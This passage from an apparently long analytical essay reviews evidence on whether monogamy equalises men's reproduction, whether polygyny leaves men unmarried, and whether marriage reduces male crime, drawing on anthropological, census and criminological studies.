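Mark Dyble, an evolutionary anthropologist, studied the question by comparing the proportion of full siblings across species. Couples who have children only with each other produce full siblings, while polygyny, remarriage and affairs produce half-siblings. He combined genetic data from ancient burial sites with ethnographic data from 94 societies. According to the University of Cambridge's *Humans rank between meerkats and beavers in monogamy 'league table'*, an average of 66 per cent of human siblings were full siblings. The figure was 73 per cent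 for beavers, 60 per cent for meerkats, 6 per cent for mountain gorillas and 4 per cent for chimpanzees. Even the human societies with the lowest proportion of full siblings had a higher proportion than most non-monogamous species.

Since most societies permit polygyny, the high human average supports the view that much monogamous reproduction happens without a law requiring it. But the measure only shows whether parents have children with one partner or several, and it leaves out everyone who has no children. If half the men in a society never married and the other half had one wife each, every sibling would be a full sibling, although men's reproduction would be very unequal. Half-siblings are also ambiguous, because they can result from a widow remarrying as well as from a man having two wives.

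### What status still brings

Monogamy could change how much men gain from status and still leave their reproduction about as unequal as before, for instance if luck or health became more important than rank. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies, which measured status as wealth, political influence, hunting ability or physical strength. The numbers below are approximately correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Positive numbers always mean that status helps.

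| Link between a man's status and | Polygyny present | Polygyny absent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Number of children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Success in finding mates | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Survival of his children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Quality of his wife | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Men's status is modestly linked to their number of surviving children whether or not polygyny is present, but the link is about a third weaker without it. Status accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in men's surviving children where polygyny is present and 4 per cent where it is absent. Among male monkeys and apes, the correlation between rank and mating success is much higher, at about 0.80.

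Without polygyny, high-status men tended to have wives who were younger, healthier or more productive, or who had children at shorter intervals, but this link was absent with polygyny. Plausibly, a man who may marry only once uses his status to get the wife he most wants. Women's families may in turn compete for high-status men. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that dowries, which a bride's family pays, are more common in monogamous societies with large differences in wealth.

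One of these results fits poorly with Henrich and colleagues' expectation that monogamy leads successful men to put more effort into their children. Men's higher status was linked to better survival of their children only in societies with polygyny. However, polygyny was common in just two of the nine populations behind this result, so the result provides little evidence about men with many wives.

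Von Rueden and Jaeggi recorded whether polygyny was present, not whether a rule forbade it, so the monogamous group may include societies where no man could support a second wife. The uncertainty ranges for surviving children also overlap, at 0.23 to 0.38 with polygyny and 0.11 to 0.26 without it.

Evidence from societies with a definite rule of monogamy supports the same conclusion. In *Natural and sexual selection in a monogamous historical human population* (2012), Courtiol, Pettay and colleagues used church records of 5,923 Finns born between 1760 and 1849. Most of the variation in reproductive success came from differences in childhood survival and fertility, even among wealthier people. Men's success still varied more than women's, mainly because men differed more in their success at finding mates. The Finnish genealogies in the 18-population comparison, which cover far fewer people,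 show slightly less variation among men than among women.

In modern industrial societies, too, richer men tend to have somewhat more children. Von Rueden and Jaeggi attribute this largely to poorer men being childless more often. Liu and Lummaa (2013) also conclude that selection still favours status and wealth in men in modern societies. Among British men, the wealthier had more children but were no more likely to have had several spouses. Status helped these men either to marry at all or to have more children within marriage, and limiting the number of wives does not affect either advantage.

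### Ways round the rule

Men can regain some of the reproductive advantage that monogamous marriage takes away, and the oldest way is to have sex with women they don't marry. A rich Greek or Roman with one wife and many slave women could have as many children as a polygynist. There is no count of those children to compare with the figures from Utah or Finland, so nobody knows how far ancient monogamy equalised reproduction. It probably did more to equalise the number of legitimate heirs, which may have mattered to men who cared about passing on property and rank.

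Mistresses and casual affairs appear to add less to inequality in men's reproduction where the resulting children carry a stigma and the women are free to refuse. Henrich and colleagues describe births outside marriage in nineteenth-century Europe as demographically negligible, even though many people married late or never. If that is right, the norm restrained reproduction as well as marriage. With birth control, a powerful man today can have many lovers and few children, so equal numbers of children don't show that men have stopped competing for sex.

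Divorce and remarriage legally allow a man to have children with more than one wife. Suppose a man and a woman marry at 25 and she has her last child at 40. If the man stays, his family is complete. If he leaves and marries a woman of 28, he can go on having children for another twelve years. He would then have taken up most of the childbearing years of two women.

How much this adds to inequality among men depends on what the women do. If the first wife had also left early and had children with another man, the two men could have ended up with families of the same size. Brown and her co-authors therefore object to treating serial monogamy as a form of polygyny, though they note that men in Western societies are more likely than women to remarry.

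The data on remarriage are mixed. In modern Sweden, men who had lived with more partners had more children, while the number of partners made no difference for women. Among the Pimbwe, men with more spouses had fewer children, and women with three or more spouses did better than other women. One suggested reason is that a ban on hunting left Pimbwe men less able to support several families.

Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross (2019), in *Unpacking mating success and testing Bateman's principles in a human population*, distinguished the number of times Pimbwe people married from the number of years they spent married. Men gained more than women from additional years of marriage. But among men married for the same length of time, those with more wives had fewer children. Remarriage seems to increase the number of children a man has when it gives him more years with a fertile wife, and to reduce it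 when it only divides the years he would have had anyway among more wives. That fits the late Utah results, where successive wives let a man have children for longer but at a slower rate.

Monogamous marriage therefore reduces the reproductive advantage of status most among the highest-status men, and only if it also restrains concubinage. A man who must end one marriage before starting the next doesn't have time to father as many children as a man with a harem. The effect is smaller for moderately successful men, who lose only the chance to have a second wife at the same time and can still marry well or remarry. Poor men are still more likely to have no children, and the rule helps them only if it lets them find wives they would otherwise have lacked.

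## Does polygyny leave many men unmarried?

When a man marries two women, another man must go without a wife only if marriageable men and women are equally numerous. In polygynous populations they often aren't, so one man's second marriage doesn't necessarily leave another man single. The assumption that it does is the usual reason for thinking that polygyny leaves poor men without wives, and scholars have based large claims on it. Gaddy and colleagues quote the political scientist Rose McDermott, who writes that the men shut out of marriage are "often a majority".

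### The evidence for a shortage of wives

The main statistical evidence that polygyny leaves men single comes from Henrich and colleagues. They used data for 157 countries compiled by Kanazawa and Still, who scored every culture in an encyclopedia from 0 (monogamy is the rule and widespread) to 3 (polygyny is the rule and widespread). Kanazawa and Still then averaged the scores within each country, giving larger cultures more weight. Henrich and colleagues ran six regressions, with varying controls for income, population density, democracy, inequality and continent, to see whether countries with higher scores had more unmarried men.

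They report that going from the lowest possible score to the highest enlarges the pool of unmarried men by 13 to 27 per cent in relative terms. In the simplest regression, the predicted share of men who are unmarried rises from about 37 per cent to about 46 per cent, which is an increase of nine percentage points, or about 24 per cent. Across all six regressions, the rise is between 5 and 11 percentage points.

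The smallest estimates come from the two regressions that control for inequality, which cover only 86 countries because the others lack data. One estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standards, and the other is significant only by a lenient one. Henrich and colleagues advise against putting too much confidence in their findings. The polygyny score is crude, the inequality data are incomplete, and comparisons between whole countries support only weak conclusions.

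Another problem is that the regressions include every unmarried male aged 15 or over, so a schoolboy who will marry at 25 is counted the same as a lifelong bachelor. This inflates the figure for countries with young populations, as polygynous countries tend to have. *Polygyny, Fertility, and Savings* (Tertilt, 2005) reports that between 1960 and 1985 the population of highly polygynous African countries grew by 2.7 per cent a year, against 0.8 per cent in North America and Western Europe.

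At those growth rates, if every man in both regions married at 25 and died at 65, about 32 per cent of males over 15 would be unmarried in the African countries and 23 per cent in the Western ones. This nine-point gap is as large as the one in the simplest regression, although polygyny keeps nobody single in this example. The controls for income and continent should remove some of this distortion, but none of them measures how young a population is.

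Henrich and colleagues also infer that roughly 93 "missing men" had no wives in the Mormon community that Heath and Hadley studied, because the 90 husbands in the sample had 183 wives between them. The figure comes from subtracting husbands from wives, not from counting unmarried men, and it assumes that every additional wife would otherwise have married a bachelor from the same community. Some of these wives might have been widows, newcomers or women much younger than their husbands, from a generation with more women in it. Half of the households also belonged to the richest 2 per cent of men, so they can't represent the community as a whole.

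Even the number of wives is uncertain. Henrich and colleagues give a total of 120 wives for the 45 rich men but an average of 3.2 each, which would make 144. The same subtraction would then yield 117 missing men.

In their supplementary material, Henrich and colleagues concede that a polygynous society can avoid a pool of unmarried men if its population grows fast and men marry much younger women. They set this possibility aside because fast growth can't last forever.

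### How much polygyny can a population sustain?

Gaddy and colleagues show how much the number of men left unmarried depends on the number of women. If 40 men and 50 women want to marry, and ten of the men marry two women each, the remaining 30 men and 30 women can all pair up. With 60 women instead of 50, four men could have six wives each without leaving anybody single.

To put this generally, let *R* be the number of women per man at the ages when people marry, *p* the share of men with several wives and *w* the average number of wives those men have. If every other man has one wife, the number of wives per man is

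*pw* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*(*w* − 1).

Timæus and Reynar, in *Polygynists and their Wives in Sub-Saharan Africa*, use this expression for the ratio of married women to married men. As long as it is no greater than *R*, there are enough women for every man to marry. Setting it equal to *R* gives sustainable polygyny, the largest share of men who can have several wives while every other man can still marry one:

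*p* = (*R* − 1) / (*w* − 1).

In the earlier society of 20 men, a quarter of the men had an average of 2.6 wives, so *R* would have to be 1.4 for everyone to marry.

Above the sustainable level, polygyny leaves some men without wives. If all the women marry, the share of men left single is 1 + *p*(*w* − 1) − *R*, where *p* is the share of men who are polygynous, *w* is their average number of wives and *R* is the number of marriageable women per marriageable man. With *R* at 1.18 and polygynous men averaging 2.5 wives, 12 per cent of men can be polygynous before any man has to remain single. If 25 per cent are, about 19 per cent of men have no wife. Depending on *R*, the same amount of polygyny can therefore exclude many men in one population and none in another.

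The value of *R* depends on births, deaths and the age gap between husbands and wives. In the model that Gaddy and colleagues built, it amounts to

*R* = (1 / 1.05) × (1 + *r*)^*g* × (*S*f / *S*m).

The 1.05 is the ratio of boys to girls at birth, about 105 to 100, which slightly favours women in the marriage market. *r* is the population's yearly growth rate, and *g* is how many years older husbands are than their wives. *S*f is the proportion of girls who survive to the wives' age, and *S*m is the proportion of boys who survive to the husbands' age.

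Population growth makes more wives available to men only if they marry younger women. If the population grows by 2 per cent a year, about 22 per cent more girls are born ten years after a man's birth than in his own birth year. A ten-year age gap also means that more of the men have died by the time the women reach marrying age. Women survive better than men, which increases *R* further, especially where life expectancy is low, because more of the deaths then occur before or during the marrying years.

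Gaddy and colleagues assume that polygynous men have 2.5 wives on average. The table shows three of their cases. They state *R* for the top row, and the values of *R* in the other two rows come from the formula for sustainable polygyny.

| Life expectancy, men / women | Yearly growth | Age gap | Men's age | Women per man (*R*) | Sustainable polygyny |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 45 / 50 | 0% | None | 25 | 1.011 | 0.7% |
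| 66 / 66 | 2% | 10 years | 45 | 1.18 | 12.1% |
| 30 / 38 | 2% | 10 years | 45 | 1.78 | 52.3% |

In the top row, 0.011 divided by 1.5 is 0.0073, or 0.7 per cent. The conventional view is nearly right there, because almost any polygyny will leave some men single. In the bottom row, more than half of all men can have several wives without leaving any men single.

Fast growth accounts for only part of that high figure. With the same mortality and age gap but no growth, *R* would be about 1.46 and sustainable polygyny about 31 per cent. Heavy male mortality can therefore support a good deal of polygyny without growth, although Henrich and colleagues are right that no population can grow quickly for ever.

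However, the two higher figures describe men of 45. By that age many of a man's rivals have died, particularly where life expectancy is 30. A 25-year-old in the same population has more competitors, so the figures don't show that he can find a wife yet. The model is about whether there are enough women for men of a given age, and it is consistent with men waiting many years to marry before that age.

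The model also assumes that nobody moves in or out, that birth and death rates stay constant, and that people choose partners at random except by age and sex. Gaddy and colleagues think the last assumption makes their estimates too low, because sorting by wealth, education and status would probably allow more polygyny.

### Where the extra wives come from

In the highly polygynous countries that Tertilt studied, husbands are on average almost seven years older than their first wives. With population growth of 2.7 per cent a year, the younger generation of women is about 20 per cent larger, enough for a fifth of men to have two wives each. Almost all men in these countries have married by their late forties. This is direct evidence against large numbers of lifelong bachelors, and it comes from the same research that Henrich and colleagues used to compare fertility and age gaps.

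Remarriage also increases the supply of wives. Timæus and Reynar explain that women in polygynous societies often outlive their much older husbands, that divorce is common, and that in most of Africa widows and divorced women soon remarry. Many women there therefore have two or more husbands in succession.

An age gap between spouses can arise because men marry late or because women marry early. Timæus and Reynar write that widespread polygyny in Africa has required both, with most men waiting until well into their twenties. In Tertilt's averages, polygynous countries differ from monogamous countries near the equator more in women's age at first marriage (18.9 instead of 23.4) than in men's (25.8 instead of 26.9). If girls' early marriage is what keeps wives available, polygyny may do harm even where it leaves few men unmarried.

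The surplus of younger women may also be shrinking. Age gaps between spouses are wider in sub-Saharan Africa than anywhere else, according to Kyei's *Trends in spousal age difference at first marriage in Sub-Saharan Africa*, but both men and women there now marry later. If the age gap fell from seven years to five and annual population growth fell from 2.7 to 2 per cent, the surplus would fall from 20 per cent to 10, and only half as many men could have two wives without leaving others single.

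In *The marriage squeeze*, De Swardt and Hartwig (2025) conclude that changes of this kind are already making competition for wives harder. Using surveys from 1991 to 2023, they adjusted the ratio of men to women in the marriage market for the intensity of polygyny. By this measure, the surplus of men has remained high since 2006, especially in rural areas and among Muslims. They attribute this to slower population growth and narrower age gaps between spouses, which increase the effect of polygyny. These men may still marry late rather than never, but the demographic cushion that Gaddy and colleagues describe is not a permanent feature of African societies.

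### Counting unmarried men

Gaddy and colleagues then looked for unmarried men in 84.1 million records from 74 censuses, taken in 30 countries between 1969 and 2016. Twenty of the countries are in sub-Saharan Africa, and the others are in North Africa, the Middle East, Asia and Oceania. Within each census, they compared localities (11,943 in all) to see whether more men in their twenties had never married where a larger share of husbands were polygynous.

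In only six of the 74 censuses did places with more polygyny have significantly more unmarried men, as expected. Such places had significantly fewer unmarried men in 34 censuses, and there was no significant association in the other 34. The six censuses that fit the expected pattern were from Burkina Faso, Malawi, Mozambique and South Africa, and Mozambique was the only country where the pattern held in every available census.

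These results don't depend on one way of measuring polygyny or bachelorhood. Gaddy and colleagues tried 116,424 combinations of measures, age ranges and statistical tests. Negative associations between polygyny and bachelorhood outnumbered positive ones in 99.98 per cent of the combinations, and no combination produced a positive association in more than 18 per cent of the censuses. A local surplus of women explains little of the negative association. When the researchers controlled for the sex ratio in the 34 censuses with a negative association, the association typically shrank by no more than 18 per cent.

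This is strong evidence that one can't infer a large number of bachelors from a high rate of polygyny, but weaker evidence about how polygyny affects men's marriages. All 116,424 combinations use the same localities, so anything misleading about those localities affects them all. Remote farming districts, for instance, may have both more polygyny and earlier marriage than towns. Polygyny could then be delaying men's marriages in the countryside even though rural men still marry sooner than men in towns.

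Migration could mislead in the same way. If young men who can't find wives leave a polygynous district for a town, the district will have fewer bachelors and the town more. The control for the sex ratio should account for much of this, because a district that loses young men has more women per man.

The 1880 US census allows a historical comparison because it recorded almost the whole population when Mormon polygyny was still widespread. It doesn't reliably identify polygynous households, so Gaddy and colleagues used other historical evidence to pick out 24 counties with Mormon polygyny, 21 of them in Utah, out of 2,475.

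The share of men in their twenties who had never married was lower in these 24 Mormon counties than in the rest of the West, the Midwest or the Northeast. Only the South had a lower share. The comparison with the rest of the West is skewed because so many single men had migrated there. But in 19 of the 24 counties, a smaller share of young men was unmarried than in the average non-Mormon county with the same ratio of men to women.

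The finding is hard to reconcile with the 93 missing men. If Mormon polygyny had kept more men from marrying than it gave wives to, as that figure suggests for the 90 households, the effect should have been visible in the counties where nearly all the polygynists lived. But some rejected men may have left Utah, in which case they would not appear in its county census figures.

### Why might polygynous places have more married men?

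A surplus of women explains why polygyny need not leave men single, but not why men are so often more likely to marry in polygynous places, even after controlling for the sex ratio. Gaddy and colleagues suggest that people in these places value marriage and children more, so young men face more pressure to marry and get more help from their families and communities to do so. In their account, this raises the marriage rate by more than polygyny lowers it.

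They draw a parallel with China, where sex-selective abortion has caused a shortage of women. China still has far fewer unmarried men than Japan or Taiwan, where norms in favour of marriage are weaker. The same reasoning could explain the American exception. White women in the South had few opportunities for paid work and depended more on marriage, and the deaths of so many men in the Civil War had made women anxious about finding husbands.

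Some evidence from Africa directly supports this explanation. In Kenya in the 1980s, both men and women wanted larger families in communities with more polygyny, and a later study found the same pattern across 29 African countries. Across 38 countries, fewer men were childless at 40 where polygyny was more common. But wanting many children is not quite the same as wanting everyone to marry, and Gaddy and colleagues say their explanation still needs a systematic test.

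If this explanation is right, it partly supports Henrich and colleagues' theory, which it seems to refute, because it implies that polygyny does make it harder for some men to marry and that strong norms offset this. A society that banned polygyny and kept those norms might then have even fewer unmarried men, or men who married younger. The theory is about this effect of a ban, which a simple comparison of polygynous with monogamous places can't reveal if the places also differ in how much their people value marriage.

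### Deng's case for a delay

Deng argues that the census analysis missed the marriage squeeze because it measured polygyny badly. Gaddy and colleagues counted the share of husbands with more than one wife, which is the same whether a fifth of husbands have two wives or a fifth have five. Deng instead uses the ratio of married women to married men, which is 1.2 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. This ratio fits Gaddy and colleagues' own model better, because whether everyone can marry in that model depends on how the ratio compares with *R*.

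The ratio also avoids a problem with how the census records households. The census data link a wife to her husband only if the two live in the same household. In much of Africa, co-wives have separate dwellings within a compound, so a census taker may list a polygynous family as several households and miss the polygyny.

Deng also objects to running a separate regression for each census, because many censuses cover fewer than 50 localities, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. Deng therefore pooled the censuses but still compared localities only with others in the same census.

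In the pooled results, a higher ratio of wives to husbands strongly predicts that men aged 15 to 29 have never married. The link is strongest at ages 20 to 24, weakens steadily after that and nearly vanishes in the forties. This fits the idea that polygyny delays marriage for men but almost all of them eventually marry. Controlling for schooling, population density and the sex ratio makes the pattern sharper.

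The letter is inconsistent about how much data it uses. Its text refers to 58 censuses in 30 countries, while the caption to its main comparison gives 64 censuses in 27 countries. The text also doesn't explain why the number of countries is still 30, as in the original study, when data for Nigeria were unavailable. The published version contains the same discrepancy. This is no reason to think the age pattern is wrong, but it leaves unclear which places produced it. Deng has released the data and code, so other researchers can check.

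The ratio can rise even without polygyny. If 20 husbands leave a village of 100 married couples and 50 bachelors to work in a mine, 100 wives and 80 husbands remain, and the ratio rises from 1 to 1.25. The bachelors' share of the remaining men also rises, from 33 to 38 per cent. A census that counted only the people present would therefore show a link between the ratio and bachelorhood, even though no man had two wives. Controlling for the sex ratio reduces this problem, but that control is disputed.

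### Bad controls and weak predictions

In their reply, Gaddy and colleagues accept that polygyny can increase bachelorhood where it exceeds the sustainable level, but they expect no direct effect below that level. They object that averaging over all the censuses hides this difference between places.

They also argue that at least two of Deng's three controls are "bad controls", meaning that including them can distort the estimate. One is the sex ratio. If polygyny leads young men to move away, the change in the sex ratio is part of its effect, and holding the ratio constant removes that part. This objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how polygyny affects the number of bachelors in a district, but it is weaker if the question is whether polygyny leaves men without wives, because the men who moved away may still be single elsewhere.

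Comparing districts with equal schooling can exaggerate polygyny's effect on the number of bachelors. Suppose that polygyny reduces schooling and that living near a city increases it. A polygynous district with as much schooling as a monogamous one is then more likely to be near a city. If city life also makes men marry later, the polygynous district will have more bachelors because of the city rather than polygyny. Deng, however, treats schooling as a stand-in for marriage norms, which would have to be held constant for a fair comparison. Both readings are plausible, and the census data alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

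Gaddy and colleagues say they wanted to find out how much polygyny matters in practice, so they prefer the association without controls, which is often negative. They add that Deng's ratio, used without controls, reproduces their results, although Deng describes most of the associations as positive. They conclude that polygyny is a poor predictor of bachelorhood, and so an even poorer predictor of any violence that bachelors might cause.

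That evidence is a good reason not to use the polygyny rate to guess where unmarried men are numerous, but it doesn't show what a ban would do. Umbrellas keep people drier, yet people carrying them may be wetter than people without them, because they are the ones out in the rain. Similarly, polygyny could delay men's marriages and still be most common where men marry early for other reasons.

Tapsoba, in *Polygyny and the Economic Determinants of Family Formation in Sub-Saharan Africa*, studied how changes in a region's income caused by rainfall or crop prices affect marriage. Young bachelors and older married men compete for the same brides, and the married men's demand responds more to income. Tapsoba found that in areas where an additional wife normally costs a man little, girls who reached the main marrying ages in years of low income were more likely to become the first or only wives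 of young men.

When older men can't afford another wife, some young men marry women who would otherwise have married the older men. This supports Deng's view that the competition is real, but it doesn't establish how many years polygyny adds to a typical bachelor's wait, or whether a permanent ban would have the same effect as a bad harvest.

### Does waiting matter?

The two sides now largely agree that in most places with modern census data, polygyny doesn't leave many men permanently without wives. This evidence comes mostly from Africa since 1969 and can't rule out large-scale exclusion in ancient empires. But huge royal harems alone would not have excluded many men; polygyny would also have had to be common among men of much lower rank. In a country with a million husbands, a ruler with a thousand wives raises the average number of wives per husband by only 0.001.

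Polygyny probably also makes some men marry later, but how much later is uncertain. Gaddy and colleagues doubt that the delay matters. They argue that if men in polygynous communities normally wait until they are 25 to 30, they still marry earlier than men in the West, and few people would expect them to join an insurgency such as Boko Haram in the meantime. Deng in effect replies that men in these traditional societies might marry even younger without polygyny. This is the more relevant comparison, because the alternative to a Nigerian village with polygyny is the same village without it.

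When men marry later, the number of bachelors can rise permanently, even if every man eventually marries. In a population of constant size where nobody dies before 65, 14 per cent of men aged 15 to 64 are single at any time if all men marry at 22, and 24 per cent if they marry at 27. The later age produces as many single men as there would be if about 12 per cent never married and the rest still married at 22.

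Those two groups of bachelors may behave very differently. By the earlier reasoning about gambles, a man who will otherwise never marry should take almost any chance of getting a wife, whereas a man who expects to marry at 27 has good reason to stay alive and out of prison until then. If bachelors are dangerous because they have no hope of marrying, a delay should do little harm as long as they are confident that they will eventually marry. But if the daily life of a married man keeps him out of trouble, each year of waiting is another year without that restraint, however good his prospects.

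## Do men commit more crime because they are unmarried?

Unmarried men commit more murder, robbery and rape than married men. They also gamble, drink and take drugs more, even when researchers compare men of the same age, class and ethnicity. Henrich and colleagues concede that this doesn't prove marriage restrains anyone, because a violent or drunken man may have trouble finding a wife.

Researchers have tried to get around this problem in two ways. Some follow the same men through years with and without a wife, which can show whether marriage makes a man less likely to commit crime. Others compare places where men outnumber women to different degrees. This can show what happens when some men have little hope of marrying and the rest have to compete harder.

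### The same men with and without wives

The best-known study of individuals, *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?* (Sampson, Laub and Wimer, 2006), followed 475 men from central Boston from age 17 to 32, and 52 of them to age 70. The men were born between 1924 and 1932 and had spent time in a Massachusetts reform school as boys. The study compared each man's married years with his own unmarried years, and found that the men were on average about 35 per cent less likely to commit a crime when married. Henrich and colleagues add that the likelihood fell by about half for property and violent crimes, and that offending rose again after a divorce or a wife's death.

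Interviews with the men suggested some reasons why marriage might reduce crime. Wives gave many of them support they had never had, and the men spent evenings at home instead of with friends. Some also came to see themselves differently. These explanations have little to do with competition for wives, but if marriage reduces crime for any reason, a rule that lets more men marry should reduce it too.

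Horney and colleagues found a larger effect in Nebraska. They asked 658 newly imprisoned men about their lives in the months before their arrest and in the two previous calendar years. According to Henrich and colleagues, a man was about half as likely to commit a crime while living with a wife, after controlling for work, school, drink and drugs. The reduction was similar to that from starting school and much larger than that from probation or parole. It was largest for assault and smallest for property crime.

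Living with a girlfriend made no difference to how much crime men committed. This may be because a marriage recognised by the community restrains men in a way that a private relationship doesn't, or because some women will live with a man who still steals and fights but won't marry him until he stops.

The link between marriage and less crime extends beyond men with criminal records. *Partnership Transitions and Antisocial Behavior in Young Adulthood*, which uses a national American panel of 15,875 people, reports that the same people committed fewer offences and used fewer drugs when they were married.

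### Settling down before the wedding

Comparing a man with himself at different times removes the influence of anything that stays the same throughout his life, such as his childhood, but not of things that change. If a man finds steady work, stops drinking and loses touch with his old friends, he may give up crime and become more attractive as a husband at the same time.

Suppose a man commits ten, eight, six, four and then two crimes in the five years before his wedding, and two a year after it. Someone who compared his average before the wedding, six crimes a year, with his average afterwards would credit marriage with a two-thirds reduction, even though he was already down to two a year before he married.

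Sampson and colleagues tried to correct for such changes by weighting their data. They gave more weight to years in which a man's marital status was surprising given his history, so that his recorded history no longer predicted whether he was married. This corrects only for recorded changes. In *How Much Can We Trust Causal Interpretations of Fixed-Effects Estimators*, Bjerk used an American survey of young people to show that the remaining bias can be large, and that such weighting may make it worse.

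*Does marriage reduce crime?* (Skardhamar, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015), which has the same title as the Boston study, reviewed 58 studies. Most found that people committed less crime after marrying, and the results were more consistent for men than for women. But none ruled out selection, the possibility that the people who marry, or the times when they marry, differ in ways that also affect crime. Only a few checked whether crime fell before or after the wedding, and in some of those it fell before.

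Norwegian records show the order of events. *Understanding the Marriage Effect* (Lyngstad and Skardhamar, 2013) traced 120,821 men who first married between 1995 and 2001. For each year before and after the wedding, it estimated how likely the men were to commit at least one offence that the police later solved. The estimates below are converted into odds, with the wedding year set at 1.

| Year | Any offence | Serious crime |
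|---|---:|---:|
| Five years before | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| Three years before | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| One year before | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Wedding year | 1 | 1 |
| One year after | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Three years after | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| Five years after | 1.12 | 1.26 |

The men's offending fell steadily until they married and then rose a little. For serious crimes, more than half of the earlier fall had disappeared within five years. Lyngstad and Skardhamar suggest that men prone to crime marry during unusually calm periods, so some return to crime is to be expected afterwards.

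The fall in offending before the wedding may partly reflect ageing, since most men commit fewer crimes as they leave their twenties. The analysis adjusts for the men's age at marriage, but not for the ten years they aged over the period. Ageing can't explain the rise after the wedding, though, because it should have reduced offending further.

*Family Formation and Crime* (Massenkoff and Rose, 2024), a study from Washington State, deals better with age. Massenkoff and Rose linked arrests to marriage and birth records for 243,570 husbands, all of whom had a child with their wives at some point, and compared them with men who married later in life, at the same ages. About two years before the wedding, the future husbands' arrests began to fall faster than the comparison group's. Their arrests had dropped by about half by the wedding and then stayed level, while the comparison group's kept falling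 as those men approached their own weddings.

Massenkoff and Rose conclude that marriage comes at the end of a long decline in a man's offending. This is evidence against the idea that the wedding itself reforms men. It is weaker evidence against Henrich and colleagues' theory, because a man has something to lose as soon as he is confident of marrying, which may be long before the wedding. He may also change because his girlfriend insists on it. The wife of one of the Boston men told him before they married that he had to choose between her and his friends. The arrest records don't show whether a relationship calmed a man down or he calmed down first and then found somebody willing to marry him.

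### Brothers, twins and the choice of wife

Comparing relatives removes some of the differences between men who marry and men who don't. *The role of marriage in criminal recidivism* (2017) covers 239,328 Swedish men convicted before age 20. At any given time, those who had married were reoffending at 0.55 times the rate of those who hadn't. The figure was 0.53 among pairs of brothers who both had convictions, and 0.55 among cousins.

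The gap in reoffending between married and unmarried men did not narrow when the Swedish researchers compared brothers, who share their parents and much of their upbringing. It should have narrowed if men from troubled families were both more likely to reoffend and less likely to marry. The researchers concluded that the effect of marriage was probably largely causal. Family background looks like a poor explanation, but a comparison of brothers can't rule out that one of them had begun to settle down before he married, as the men in Norway and Washington State did.

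An American twin study by the psychologist S. Alexandra Burt, described in Live Science's *Marriage Mellows Men, Study Shows*, found evidence that less antisocial men are more likely to marry and that marriage also improves men's behaviour. Men who had married by 29 had behaved less antisocially when they were younger, but even the more aggressive men became less antisocial after marrying. The study also compared married men with their unmarried identical twins, who share their genes, so genes couldn't explain the difference in behaviour. But whatever led one twin to marry and not the other may also have affected his behaviour.

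The effect also depends on whether the wife is law-abiding. Andersen, Andersen and Skov (2015), in *Effect of Marriage and Spousal Criminality on Recidivism*, studied 102,839 Danish men with previous convictions. They matched men who married with similar men who stayed single, and found that marriage reduced reoffending only if the wife had no criminal record. In the Swedish data, men who married a woman with a history of deviant behaviour reoffended more. Perhaps law-abiding wives keep their husbands out of trouble, or perhaps only men who are already reforming can marry them. In either case, a rule that only made more wives available to men with convictions wouldn't guarantee less crime.

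### Partners, children and a change in Danish law

In Nebraska, only wives seemed to reduce men's offending. In the Nordic countries, where most couples live together before marrying, moving in together seems to matter more than the wedding. Lyngstad and Skardhamar cite Jukka Savolainen's study of Finnish offenders, in which crime fell with cohabitation but not with marriage. More recent Finnish records show a similar pattern among young people in general. The same person was 25 to 50 per cent less likely to be suspected of a crime while living with a partner or spouse than while single, and marriage brought no further reduction overall.

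A committed relationship may therefore be what restrains men, and marriage signals one in some societies but only confirms it in others. This limits how far the evidence applies to polygyny, because an unmarried Finnish man often has a partner, while a man who can't marry in a society that strictly controls unmarried women may be unable to have any lasting relationship.

Fatherhood provides clearer evidence of cause and effect because a pregnancy begins at a definite time, which many couples haven't planned. Massenkoff and Rose found that men's arrests for property crimes, drugs and drink-driving fell by about 20 per cent, mostly six or seven months before the birth, when many would have just learned of the pregnancy. They also compared unmarried fathers of living children with unmarried men whose children were stillborn. The two groups had similar trends in arrests before the pregnancy.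 Afterwards, the fathers of living children's chance of being arrested in any six-month period fell by about one percentage point relative to the other men's, or 17 per cent of the average rate.

This fits the theory that a man with a family has reason to be careful. But unmarried parents accounted for nearly all of the lasting reduction, and most such couples in the United States separate within five years, so the men seem to have changed without a wife to watch over them. Arrests for domestic violence, however, rose from fewer than 10 a month per 10,000 men just before the pregnancy to about 15 just after the birth, which offset about half of the fall in other arrests.

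The ideal test of whether marriage itself reduces crime would stop some men, chosen without regard to their behaviour, from marrying. Denmark came close in 2002, when it stopped couples from using marriage to bring a foreign spouse into the country until both were at least 24. This had been the most common kind of marriage among young men from ethnic minorities. The reform reduced the share of these men who were married, by 24 per cent at age 24 and by 10 per cent at age 30, but their risk of a criminal conviction didn't change at either age.

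The Danish result is evidence against the view that delaying marriage makes men dangerous, but it concerns only one kind of marriage, often arranged by the families, and convictions miss most crime. The reform also left most men's marriages unaffected, so its effect on the whole group would be small even if marriage had a considerable effect on offending. If half of the men would otherwise have been married at 24, and married men offended half as often as single men, the reform would have raised offending by only 8 per cent.

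The same arithmetic can be used to estimate roughly how much polygyny might raise crime by delaying marriage. In the earlier example, raising men's age at marriage from 22 to 27 increased the share of men aged 15 to 64 who were single from 14 to 24 per cent. This delay would raise men's crime by about 5 per cent if marriage itself reduces a man's offending by 35 per cent, and by about 9 per cent if marriage halves it. The true figure could be higher because men in their twenties commit more crime than older men, or close to zero if selection explains most of the difference in offending. Even if the Boston and Nebraska results are accepted in full, the loss of married life accounts for only a modest increase in crime. For the effect to be larger, fiercer competition for wives would also have to change how men behave.

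### Too many men in China and India

The most detailed evidence on competition comes from China, where the one-child policy and a preference for sons produced a surplus of young men. According to Henrich and colleagues, the number of males per female rose from 1.053 in 1988 to 1.095 in 2004, while crime nearly doubled. Men committed about 90 per cent of the crimes.

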